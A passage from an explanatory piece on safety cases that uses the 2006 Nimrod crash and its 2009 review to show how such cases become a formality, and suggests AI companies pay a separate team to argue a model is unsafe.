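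Fixed rules are also still necessary when there is no time to argue, such as when an on-call engineer has 30 minutes to decide whether an alarm is false. The safety case can explain beforehand why the limit is 30 minutes and what might go wrong if she waited an hour.

Preparing a safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had missed serious design flaws they should have caught. They had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. An AI company could guard against this by paying a separate team to argue that the model is unsafe, and by rewarding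 that team for each flaw it finds in the safety case.
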